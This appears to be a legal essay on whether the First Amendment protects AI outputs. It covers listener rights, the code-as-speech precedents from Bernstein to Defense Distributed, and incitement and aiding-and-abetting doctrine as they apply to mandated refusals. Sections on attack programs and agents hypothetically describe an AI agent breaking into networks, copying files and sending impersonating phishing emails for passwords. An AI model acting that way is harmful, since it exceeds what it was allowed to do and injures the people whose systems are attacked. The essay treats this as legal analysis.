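Austin and Levy answer that a listener's right exists only if there is speech to hear. If the government cut down a forest to build a road, an environmental group could not sue for the right to hear the wind in the trees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar argument about the sound of a falling tree, although it calls the listener's right perhaps the most compelling argument for protection. But it argues that human speech remains protected when a model passes it on. A model that quotes a scientist's article would be passing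 on the scientist's speech.

### Salib's answer to the listener argument

Salib agrees that people have a First Amendment interest in reading what a model writes, but he argues that the interest is weak when nobody with rights is speaking. In most cases about listeners, he says, the speaker has rights too, and courts protect both strongly because the right to speak would mean little if the government could stop willing people from listening. Only cases in which the speaker has no right to speak can show how strong the listener's right is on its own.

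He does not think advertising is a clear example. Courts often say they protect advertisements for the sake of consumers, but an advertisement can also express its maker's political views, as one for abortion services did in a 1975 case.

*Kleindienst* is Salib's main example. Mandel was abroad and had no First Amendment rights, so the Court considered only the professors' interest in hearing him. The law kept out people who advocated communism, and a similar restriction on Americans' speech would almost certainly have been unconstitutional. But the Court did not apply strict scrutiny and accepted a "legitimate and bona fide" reason for keeping Mandel out.

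Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, objects that *Kleindienst* was really about immigration, where courts give the government unusual freedom. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the government tried to deport Harry Bridges, a union leader, over his links to communism. That was also an immigration case, but Bridges had First Amendment rights because he was already in the United States. The Court gave him much stronger protection than it gave in *Kleindienst*, though formally it only interpreted a statute. Salib concludes that the speaker's rights explain the different results.

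His other example, *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), is not an immigration case. California barred journalists from choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews. The Court decided that prisoners had no right to such interviews, which left only the journalists' interest in hearing from the prisoners. It then upheld the rule because the state had a substantial reason for it. Press attention had made some prisoners so influential that they caused serious discipline problems.

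That leaves *Lamont*, in which listeners won although the senders were abroad. Salib reads the decision as mainly about privacy. The government made people ask for communist mail, which forced them to identify themselves as possible dissidents. He therefore thinks the case has little bearing on a right simply to listen.

If Salib is right, a government would need only a genuine and legitimate reason to make models withhold help with weapons. He thinks such a requirement would be easier to justify than the law in *Kleindienst*, because it would have nothing to do with anyone's politics and would be much more closely connected to the harm it was meant to prevent.

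His reading of the cases is open to doubt. In *Kleindienst* the Court relied expressly on Congress's power to exclude foreigners, and the government's stated reason was that Mandel had broken the conditions of an earlier visit. *Bridges* does not settle the matter. Bridges had First Amendment rights and Mandel did not, but Bridges was also already living in the country, and courts have long protected residents facing deportation more than foreigners seeking entry. *Pell* concerned a prison, and courts also tend to defer to prison officials. Neither *Kleindienst* nor *Pell* involved a government restricting what ordinary adults could read at home.

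Salib's reading of *Lamont* has some basis, since the majority did object to making people ask for their mail. But Justice Brennan's separate opinion relied directly on the right to receive publications. Salib's reading would also count against the access rule, which likewise makes users identify themselves. The comparison is imperfect because a virologist's request doesn't signal political dissent. Even so, a court could adopt Salib's theory and still object more to the access rule than Salib would to a simple ban.

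### What courts have done so far

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech. Branum (2026) points out in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* that she still let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's messages. A developer could use the same approach to challenge a mandated refusal without having to claim the answers as its own.

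The judge ruled on the company's request to dismiss the case, before a jury had heard any evidence. She let the product liability and negligence claims go ahead, and the parties settled in January 2026. She declined to call the output speech at that stage, but she did not find that it could never be speech, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

A suit by xAI against Minnesota comes closer to testing whether a state can require a model to refuse. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" applies to website operators and software developers that let users make realistic images of an identifiable person showing intimate body parts that the original photograph did not show. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Like the output ban, the law makes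 a company responsible for preventing a specified kind of output.

Minnesota enacted the ban in May 2026, with only one legislator voting against it. xAI sued on July 27, days before the law took effect. The company called it a content-based ban on speech and "the tools of visual expression", a description that covers both the image and the tool the user makes it with.

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank declined to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law while xAI's lawsuit continued. He ruled that xAI had not shown the required immediate and irreparable harm. xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his remark that a company in real fear of such harm would have sued sooner. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses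 bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports. He acknowledged that the constitutional issues were complex and left them for later, according to MPR News (2026).

On October 2 a federal appeals court suspended the law while it considers xAI's appeal. Courts usually ask whether the appealing party is likely to win before they grant such a request, so the order is encouraging for xAI. But they also weigh the harm to each side, and the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it doesn't show whether the judges think an AI-generated image is speech.

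A win for xAI would not settle the question for help with weapons. Someone who uploads a photograph and tells a model how to alter it controls more of the result than someone who asks a question. The harm also differs, since a nudified image injures the person it depicts as soon as others see it, whereas weapons instructions injure people only if someone acts on them.

### Who could sue, and over which right

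Branum thinks courts should spend less time on whether a machine's output is speech in general and ask whose rights a particular law burdens. If a law required a model to refuse, several people could have a claim.

| Who sues | Right they would assert | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for itself | To express its own views, exercise editorial judgement and avoid a compelled design | It never sees the answer and often disowns it |
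| Developer, for its users | The users' right to receive information | Salib thinks this right is weak when no speaker has rights |
| User | To receive information and to use a tool for creating speech | The same weakness, and the user may have other sources or tools |
| Reader of the user's work | To receive what the user would have published | The law restricts the model's answer, not the user's publication |

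A developer that publishes its model weights might also argue that the law restricts its right to publish code. The virologist would probably be the most sympathetic plaintiff, because she could explain why she needs the answers. The developer could better challenge the whole law, because it knows how many harmless answers its filters block.

Branum also worries that people could lose their anonymity online if the law treats a model's answers as nobody's speech. If the First Amendment protected human writing but not machine writing, websites and officials would need to tell them apart, which current tools cannot do reliably. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others. Officials might instead make people prove who they are before posting.

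This objection is weaker against a mandated refusal than against a rule about social media posts. Branum accepts that a law aimed at a known chatbot company does not require anyone to guess who wrote a text. The danger is that a court might adopt the idea in a weapons case, where it seems harmless, and another court might then apply it to machine-written political posts.

### The four sample outputs

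The theories differ most on the textbook explanation of how a pathogen causes disease. If readers have a strong right to receive information from a model, the student's claim is about as strong as it would be for a library book. If a model's answer is nobody's speech, the same paragraph could have full protection in the book and little or none in the model's answer. But when Salib treats models as tools for speech, he says that regulators should not forbid answers about chemistry in general, and the same reasoning would presumably protect basic biology. The student's claim would also be stronger if the model quoted the textbook, because the textbook has a human author.

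The no-speaker argument applies better to tailored troubleshooting for someone making a weapon. The model works out an answer to one person's problem, so the developer could not have known it in advance, and the user asked because he did not know it. Under Volokh and colleagues' argument, the user would still have an interest in reading the reply. The government would then have to defend its ban under the First Amendment, though it might still win.

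The attack program also raises the question of when computer code counts as speech. Atkinson and colleagues accept that courts have protected code, but say they did so because a programmer had written it to express something. No programmer wrote this program to express something. A security researcher who asked for it could still argue that she wanted to study it and that it would help her write a report. The published report would be her own speech under all of these theories. A criminal who runs the program without reading it could hardly claim to be a reader.

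The theories largely agree that the First Amendment does not protect the break-in when an agent breaks into a computer system. The user may never see the agent's commands, so the law would burden nobody's right to listen. The developer expresses no view by letting its model steal files. The user has given an instruction, but people have no First Amendment right to have someone carry out a burglary for them. If the agent then wrote the user a summary of what it found, the summary would raise the question of speech again, but a state could ban the break-in without banning the summary.

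## When computer code counts as speech

Attack programs and the commands an AI agent gives when it breaks into a network are both text that makes a computer do something. American judges have disagreed since the 1990s about whether the First Amendment covers such text. Their cases concerned encryption, DVDs and 3D-printed guns, and none involved an AI model. But a government that banned AI-written attack tools would probably cite these cases to argue that it was regulating what software does.

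Programmers write software as source code, in a language such as C or Python that other programmers can read. A line of source code might be an instruction to add 8% tax to a price, and someone who knows the language could notice that the rate is wrong. A processor cannot run that line directly. In languages like C, a program called a compiler first translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros that hardly anyone can read.

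The main decisions come from federal appeals courts. Each court's decisions bind only the federal trial courts in its circuit, the group of states it covers, so the law on computer code can differ between, say, Ohio and New Jersey.

### Bernstein and the encryption licence

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised a way to encrypt messages, which he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper with equations and in two programs written in C. He later wrote English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to "export" any of the three versions.

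Bernstein sued in 1995. The government then moved regulation of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated posting source code online as an export if foreigners could access it. The rules exempted source code printed on paper but covered the same code on a disk.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled two to one for Bernstein. In the majority opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) first held that source code is expression when cryptographers use it as Bernstein did. Cryptographers had told the court that source code lets them state a method exactly, much as equations do for mathematicians. Colleagues can also compile the code and test whether the method is secure.

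The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a how-to manual because it can run a computer without conveying anything to the user. Fletcher answered that source code cannot control a computer until someone compiles it, so programmers must be writing it partly for each other. She also argued that a little functionality does not remove First Amendment protection, since computers would soon respond to spoken commands and that should not let the government require licenses for speech.

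Her second answer has held up better than her first. Computers now follow instructions in ordinary English, many programs run from source code without a separate compiling step, and an AI agent can write a program and run it immediately.

The panel also held that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which Fletcher considered hardly any limit. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence could not go to court. Under a 1965 Supreme Court decision, a licensing scheme for speech must keep any delay short, provide quick review by a judge, and require the censor to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed at least the first two requirements.

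Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive or decide between strict and intermediate scrutiny. But she distinguished encryption products from scientific ideas, and said that an effort to stop the flow of ideas would strike at the "heartland" of the First Amendment.

Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought source code was more like conduct than speech because people use it to build an encryption machine. He thought most people who receive the code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading it. He accepted that Bernstein sometimes used the code to express ideas and that he might win a challenge limited to his own academic work.

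In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges (Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge. She ended it in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing to sue, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The panel's opinion therefore binds no court, even in California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, but lawyers can still cite it for its reasoning.

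### Junger and Corley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on the website for his course on computers and the law. He too challenged the licence requirement as a prior restraint, according to a Harvard Law Review note, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001). In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit wrote that officials had told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it included controlled software.

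The trial judge ruled that encryption source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court thought that what the code does still mattered, but only when a judge applies intermediate scrutiny to the law. It did not apply that scrutiny itself because the government had changed its rules again. Instead, it told the trial judge to consider whether Junger could challenge the new ones.

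Eric Corley posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, and film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. The case reached the Second Circuit in New York, which built on its decision a year earlier in *Vartuli*. *Vartuli* concerned software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller expected customers to follow the signals automatically, and the court held that the First Amendment did not cover software used in that way.

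*Corley* distinguishes three audiences for code, according to Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a recent decision on gun files:

- When a programmer uses code to instruct a computer, the First Amendment never protects the instruction.
- When a program communicates with the person using it, protection depends on whether it engages that person's mind or will. A brief human action that sets the program going does not turn its function into speech.
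- When programmers communicate with each other through code, the First Amendment covers both source code and object code.

Corley had published his program where other programmers could read it, so the First Amendment covered what he did. But the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because it targeted only the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a DVD. *Corley* is therefore a more useful precedent for a government than *Junger*, even though both courts accepted that code can be speech.

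### New Jersey's ban on sharing gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns with a 3D printer, including files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing such files for the state's residents. Four months later the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

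New Jersey's statute covers "digital instructions" in the form of design files, or other code stored as a digital model, that someone can use to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. A licensed manufacturer can still receive these files, so the statute in effect restricts who can get them. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and turns away New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence. New York's later law on 3D printers instead concerns what the machines will print.

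The company sued with the Second Amendment Foundation, some of whose members want the files. Courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years about where the suit belonged. A New Jersey judge dismissed the case in 2023, and the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal in February 2026.

Defense Distributed had argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. Krause, who wrote the court's opinion, held that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts must not assume it does, because code is inherently functional. Anyone challenging a law on code must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

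She also rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score. She reasoned that playing or writing music is always expressive, and that a score, unlike a program, cannot perform an inexpressive task. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr to show that a capacity to communicate is not enough for First Amendment protection. Robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. Likewise, she wrote, laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for money, are not automatically unconstitutional.

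### Navigation charts and the five factors

The company also argued that its files are information and that information is speech, citing a 2011 Supreme Court decision about selling records of what doctors prescribe. Krause answered that the Court had assumed those records were a mere commodity. The Court struck down the restriction on selling them because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked.

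She thought gun files had more in common with aeronautical charts. The Ninth Circuit had contrasted a book about mushrooms, which it called pure thought and expression, with an aeronautical chart, which it likened to a compass. Both contain information, but a pilot uses the chart as an instrument. The comparison is not exact, because the mushroom case was about whether a publisher must pay when readers rely on mistakes, whereas New Jersey wants to keep accurate files away from people.

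To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, a court in the Third Circuit must now consider five things:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause did not work through these factors for the gun files because the company had told the court too little. In its complaint, the company did not explain which files New Jersey had banned, how people use them or what ideas they convey. Its list of files included, for example, plain text about federal gun laws, which the statute does not cover. The company said only that each file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add details, but it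 had declined.

The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech or, if they are, whether New Jersey could ban them, so the statute has not yet had to pass any First Amendment test.

The court rejected the company's claim that the words "may be used" made the statute vague. Defense Distributed said that a file one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause replied that the statute concerns what a file can do, a factual question that juries can answer. Drafters listing the kinds of weapons help that AI models must refuse could define attack programs the same way, by what they do to a computer, instead of banning "dangerous" code.

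### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. They say a court should treat code that communicates as speech, and consider what it does only when deciding how far the government may restrict it. Courts already do this with incitement, they argue, which is speech even though it can start a riot. They add that the gun files do not run by themselves, and that making a gun from one takes other software, equipment, materials and human judgement.

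Blackman and Flores also argue that the Third Circuit has broken with every other appeals court to consider the question. They cite a 2022 remark by the federal appeals court in Washington that the other circuits all agreed that writing code is speech, though nobody disputed the point in that case. The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such disagreements. Two weeks after the Third Circuit announced its five factors, a federal trial court in Florida adopted them.

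The disagreement may be narrower than the petition suggests. Bernstein wanted to publish research and Junger wanted to teach, so both could probably have satisfied the five-factor test by stating those purposes. The circuits would disagree about a plaintiff who presents readable source code but no evidence that anyone uses it to communicate. In Ohio the government would have to justify its law, but in New Jersey the plaintiff could lose before the government had to do so. This difference could decide an AI developer's challenge to a ban on attack programs.

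New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The justices asked for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (No. 26-184, 2026). By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. The petition also raises the dispute over Texas and New Jersey, so the Court could take the case without deciding the question about code. Even if the company won on that question, lower courts would still have to decide whether New Jersey's law is constitutional.

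### Attack programs

The five factors give different answers for the attack program, for the agent that carries out an intrusion and for model weights.

| Factor | Attack program | Agent's commands | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Usually source code | Text that other software runs at once | Numbers, often billions of them |
| Use | Some people study it, others only run it | The user may see only the result | Most people run them, some researchers study them |
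| Who communicates with whom | The model with the user, who may then run the program | The model with a machine | The developer with anyone who downloads them |
| Purpose | To exploit a weakness, sometimes to demonstrate it | To break into a system | To run or adapt the model |
| What it communicates | How the attack works, to a reader who knows the language | Usually nothing to a person | Very little until someone runs them |

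A security researcher who wants to study the attack program could reasonably claim coverage under all the tests. Under *Bernstein* or the five factors, she could explain that people in her field use such code to show exactly where a flaw lies, and that colleagues run it to check. *Junger* would not require that evidence, because the program is source code. Under *Corley*, she is a programmer reading code, although here a model wrote it. A court that thinks nobody speaks when a model answers would have to base coverage on her right to receive the program.

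Someone who only runs the program against a company's network would have a much weaker claim. He is using code to instruct a computer, which is unprotected under *Corley*, and he could not show the Third Circuit an expressive use. *Junger* might still help him, since its protection depends on the kind of code more than on what a particular person does with it. But a court following *Junger* would apply only intermediate scrutiny, and the government would have a strong reason to stop him.

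The output ban would apply whether someone wanted to run the code or only read it. *Corley* is the closest precedent, since the law in that case also banned a working tool that some people might only have wanted to read. A government could likewise argue that it objects to what the program does to a computer, not to what a reader might learn from it.

That argument becomes less convincing if the legislature's list also covers explanations. A model can explain a type of software flaw without writing anything a computer could run. If the law bans that explanation, the government can no longer say it is concerned only with what code does.

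A developer that challenged the whole ban in New Jersey would have to show what its users do with attack code. Its own records might show this, but they could also show that many users only wanted to run the code. The researcher would need to explain only her own work.

### Agents that carry out the attack

The government's position is strongest when an agent itself breaks into a computer system. The agent's commands go to machines, and under *Corley*, instructions to a computer are unprotected even if a programmer could read them. Krause's bank robbery example also applies, because the intrusion is not speech even though a security expert might learn a great deal from watching it.

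*Junger* helps a developer's First Amendment argument slightly more, because an agent may write source code as it works, and the Sixth Circuit called source code an expressive means of exchanging ideas. But Junger wanted to post his code for people to read. A law against the intrusion would apply whether the agent used source code, object code or a stolen password, so it would not restrict anyone's choice of words.

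Courts would still look at what the agent had done. After *Chiles*, the conversion therapy case, a state could not ban a model from discussing network security simply by calling the model an agent. The argument about conduct works when the model uses a tool to change something, such as copying files from a stranger's computer.

Some intrusions combine instructions to machines with messages to people. An agent might email an employee, pretend to be from the company's technical department, and ask for a password. That email works only if it persuades the employee, so the government could not dismiss it as an instruction to a machine. It could instead rely on the rule that the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

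The user's request to the agent is ordinary English, but it is also a command that makes software act. Fletcher's remark about spoken commands suggests that the government could not require a license for such requests just because a machine obeys them. None of the four model laws would require one. They would require the developer to stop its agent from giving the specified help, but the user could still ask for it.

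### Model weights

Model weights differ from the source code in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, so a law that keeps a developer from posting them online may not restrict publication in the ordinary sense. Training sets the numbers in a weights file, and a programmer who opens the file cannot read them as a description of a method. The code that trains or runs the model is separate and readable, and the developer could publish that code, or a paper about the model, without the weights.

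*Junger* is a weak precedent for a right to publish weights, because the Sixth Circuit was discussing source code and how programmers communicate through it. *Corley* also covers object code, but only because a trained person can get information from it. Researchers can learn something about a model by analysing its weights, so a court would have to accept that weights convey some information. But most people who download weights do so to run the model.

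The developer could reply that a digital film is also a long string of numbers that nobody can read. A state could not justify banning the file on the ground that only a machine reads it, because the machine turns it into a film for people to watch. Weights are likewise used to produce text for people to read. But a film file plays the film its makers chose, while weights can produce any number of answers that nobody chose, so the comparison helps the developer only if those answers are themselves speech.

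A university laboratory would have a better case if it published weights so that others could check its findings. It could offer the kind of evidence Bernstein did, with statements from researchers who need the weights to repeat an experiment. If a court accepted that evidence, the approval required for release would begin to resemble the encryption licence in Bernstein's case. The model law sets no deadline for the agency and does not mention review by a judge.

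In the Third Circuit, a company would need similar evidence about its own users. Asserting that model weights have scientific value would not be enough, since that argument failed when Defense Distributed made it about gun files. The government also could not win just by calling weights functional, because the court would have to consider what people do with them. The answer could differ between a small model that students study and a frontier model that companies download to write software.

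### Why these cases help less with biological instructions

A program can work without anyone understanding it, but written instructions for a biological weapon work only if someone reads them, obtains materials and carries out each step, and that person may fail through lack of skill. *Vartuli* denied First Amendment coverage to software that was meant to work without engaging the recipient's mind or will. *Corley* held that a brief human action does not change what a program is, whereas someone following weapon instructions would have to do weeks of laboratory work.

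In *Bernstein*, even the government accepted this difference. It defended its rules by contrasting source code with blueprints, recipes and how-to manuals, which it treated as expression. The form can matter a lot, because the English instructions for Snuffle, Bernstein's encryption program, contained nearly everything in its source code. Judge Nelson's view that code is a tool for building an encryption machine gave the government a reason to restrict the programs, but not the instructions, which could not run on a computer.

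New Jersey's statute has the same limit. Krause read it to cover only files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. It would probably not cover ordinary text about how to assemble a gun, so the decision gives little guidance on whether a state could ban such text.

A government might argue that biological instructions are like navigation charts. The legal scholar Robert Post, whom Krause quotes, explains that charts invite people to depend on them. Someone who reports each failed step to a chatbot and follows its next suggestion depends on it in much the same way, so the comparison is more plausible for tailored troubleshooting than for a textbook explanation. But people also depend on cookbooks and repair manuals, and the Ninth Circuit called the mushroom book expression even though readers trusted it to tell them what was safe to eat.

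Some biological outputs resemble code. A machine that makes synthetic DNA works from a file listing the sequence, and a laboratory robot follows a program. If a model produced a file for either machine, a court could compare it to a computer file for making a gun. If an AI agent operated the equipment, the government could argue that it was regulating conduct rather than speech, as it could with an agent that breaks into a network.

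AI agents could also make prose more like code. If a laboratory's agent can carry out instructions in plain English, a government could argue that they are functional because a machine can follow them. Fletcher rejected that reasoning when computers had barely begun to recognize speech. The Third Circuit's test would allow a narrower argument because it depends partly on the intended recipient. Instructions that a model sends straight to a laboratory's agent could be purely functional, while the same words sent to a student would still have a human reader.

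## Whether dangerous instructions fall outside protection

If a government cannot treat written weapons instructions as machine function rather than speech, it could argue that they belong to a category of speech the First Amendment has never protected. Incitement is the best-known of these categories, but it fits badly. Aiding a crime fits better, but that category depends on what the speaker knew or wanted, and a company whose model answers millions of strangers seldom knows what any of them is planning.

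### Incitement

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the advocacy is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to a 1964 rally on an Ohio farm, where he said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform, and the Court reversed the conviction.

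Suppose a model tells a user why one step in making a weapon failed. Every part of the test gives the government trouble:

- The answer has to advocate a crime. This one explains how to fix a problem and doesn't urge the user to do anything.
- Someone has to direct it towards lawless action. The developer did not know about the conversation and probably trained the model to refuse.
- The action has to be imminent. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court overturned the conviction of an antiwar protester who said the crowd would take the street "later", because he was at most proposing to break the law at some indefinite time. Making a biological weapon could take months.
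- The action has to be likely. Many people who ask such questions are students or researchers, and a user who does want a weapon may never manage to make one.

An attack program comes closer on timing, because a user can run it within seconds. But giving someone a program isn't advocacy either.

The *Brandenburg* test makes more sense for persuasion than for instruction. A listener with time to think may reject a call to violence, or hear someone argue against it, so the government can wait to punish the speech until violence is imminent. Someone looking for instructions has usually made up their mind, and extra time only helps them build a weapon. Eugene Volokh, who thinks the First Amendment probably protects chatbot answers, argued in a 2005 article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, that *Brandenburg* does not govern speech that helps people commit crimes.

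Courts have taken different approaches. In 1987, the Fifth Circuit applied *Brandenburg* after a 14-year-old died copying a dangerous practice described in *Hustler* magazine. It threw out the jury's award to his family because the article had not incited anyone. In 1982, the Ninth Circuit considered the case of a man suspected of selling mail-order instructions for making an illegal drug. It reasoned that people often use words to aid crimes, and that the First Amendment gives them no defence for doing so.

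### Words that help someone commit a crime

The Ninth Circuit's approach goes back to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. Agreeing would have broken Missouri's law against restraints of trade. The Supreme Court let a judge forbid the picketing because speech was an integral part of the illegal scheme. For the same reason, a lookout who shouts a warning to burglars cannot use free speech as a defense.

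A lookout in a burglary is guilty of aiding and abetting, which means helping someone commit a crime while intending the crime to succeed. The lookout knows the burglars, but the court in *Rice v. Paladin* considered whether a publisher could aid and abet a reader it had never met.

Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's former wife and their eight-year-old son, so that Horn would get about $2 million from a settlement for the boy's injuries. Perry killed them and the boy's nurse in 1993, following advice from *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Enterprises. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting murder. The trial judge dismissed the suit because he thought the First Amendment protected the book, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *'Hit man manual' publisher wins dismissal in murder case* (1996). The Fourth Circuit revived the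 suit in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997).

In an unusual concession, Paladin stipulated that it intended the book as a training manual for professional murderers, and claimed an absolute First Amendment right to publish such instruction, according to Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. The appeals court found no such right. It held that the trial judge had misread *Brandenburg*, which protects abstract teaching that violence is justified but not preparing someone to commit it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*.

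The Fourth Circuit thought a jury could infer Paladin's intent from the book and its marketing even without the stipulation. But it warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability when a publisher merely knows or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. The judges did not want news organizations to be liable for copycat crimes.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Paladin's insurer then decided not to risk a jury trial, and Paladin withdrew the book, according to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*. As a result, no jury decided whether Paladin had aided the murders.

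*Rice* helps a government because it shows that a publisher can aid a crime without dealing with the criminal. It helps much less against a typical AI developer, which forbids weapons use in its terms of service and trains its models to refuse. A company that advertised an uncensored model to would-be attackers would be much closer to Paladin's position.

The Supreme Court also emphasized intent in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). It upheld the federal law against encouraging illegal immigration because it read the law to cover only solicitation and facilitation, meaning asking someone to break the law or helping them do so. Both require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act, and the majority wrote that speech with that intent has no social value. The Court did not decide whether a government may also punish someone who knowingly helps a criminal without wanting the crime to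 happen.

### The federal ban on teaching people to make weapons

Federal law already makes it a crime to teach some of what a model might explain. Section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code covers information on making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. It does not cover ordinary hacking tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes two ways to break it:

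- teaching or distributing the information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence
- giving it to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime

Either can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Senators Dianne Feinstein and Joe Biden proposed a ban in the mid-1990s. The Senate twice passed it unanimously, and negotiators with the House twice removed it, according to a speech recorded in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997). In 1996 Congress instead told the Justice Department to study the problem.

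In April 1997 the Department of Justice reported that anyone could easily find bomb-making instructions in print and online. Its *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) distinguishes advocacy of unlawful action, general publication of lawfully obtained information, and speech that forms part of a crime, such as aiding and abetting. The department thought that under the First Amendment the government could seldom punish general publication, even of dangerous information, but could punish speech that was part of a crime.

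It therefore suggested revising the senators' proposal. Any publisher of a chemistry book knows that some reader might misuse it. Under the version Congress passed in 1999, a speaker who does not intend a crime is liable only if they know that the particular recipient intends one.

Prosecutors have rarely used section 842(p). Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website in California, pleaded guilty over bomb-making instructions on the site and received a year in prison in 2003. Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist, was tried for describing to a San Diego audience how he once made an incendiary device. The jury could not agree on a verdict in 2007, and he later pleaded guilty. Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas, pleaded guilty in 2020 after sending instructions to an undercover FBI agent who talked about attacking a politician in Texas.

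Smith's case fits the knowledge offence easily because the agent had told him what the instructions were for. Coronado's was harder because he was speaking to a roomful of people, and prosecutors had to show what he wanted them to do. A developer would be even harder to prosecute. A chemist who helps a friend troubleshoot a weapon, knowing that the friend plans to attack people with it, commits a crime, but a developer whose chatbot gives the same help probably does not. A legislature might require refusals partly to cover such cases.

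### Whether courts would add a new category

Volokh's 2005 article deals with what he calls crime-facilitating speech, which makes a crime easier whether or not the speaker wants it to. Such speech poses a difficulty because most of it also has lawful uses. A description of how burglars pick locks helps burglars, but it also helps homeowners choosing a lock and novelists writing about a burglary.

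Volokh doubts that the speaker's intent should decide the matter. Two people can publish the same chemistry lesson, one hoping to help terrorists and the other hoping to teach chemistry, and a terrorist will find both equally useful. A jury might also guess at a speaker's intent from his politics. Volokh instead proposes letting the government restrict crime-facilitating speech in three situations:

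- The speaker communicates it to a few people whom he knows to be likely criminals.
- It has virtually no lawful use.
- It could help cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear or biological attack, even if it also has lawful uses.

The third would suit a law requiring models to refuse help with biological weapons, because it depends on the harm and not on what the developer knew. It would not support a ban on most hacking tools.

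No court has adopted the proposal, and *United States v. Stevens* (2010), decided five years later, makes the third exception harder to establish. The case concerned depictions of animal cruelty, and the government argued that courts should decide whether a category of speech is protected by weighing its value against its harm to society. The Supreme Court called that idea "startling and dangerous" and said the First Amendment already reflects a judgement that the benefits of restraining the government outweigh the harms. A year later, the Court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for violent video games sold to children.

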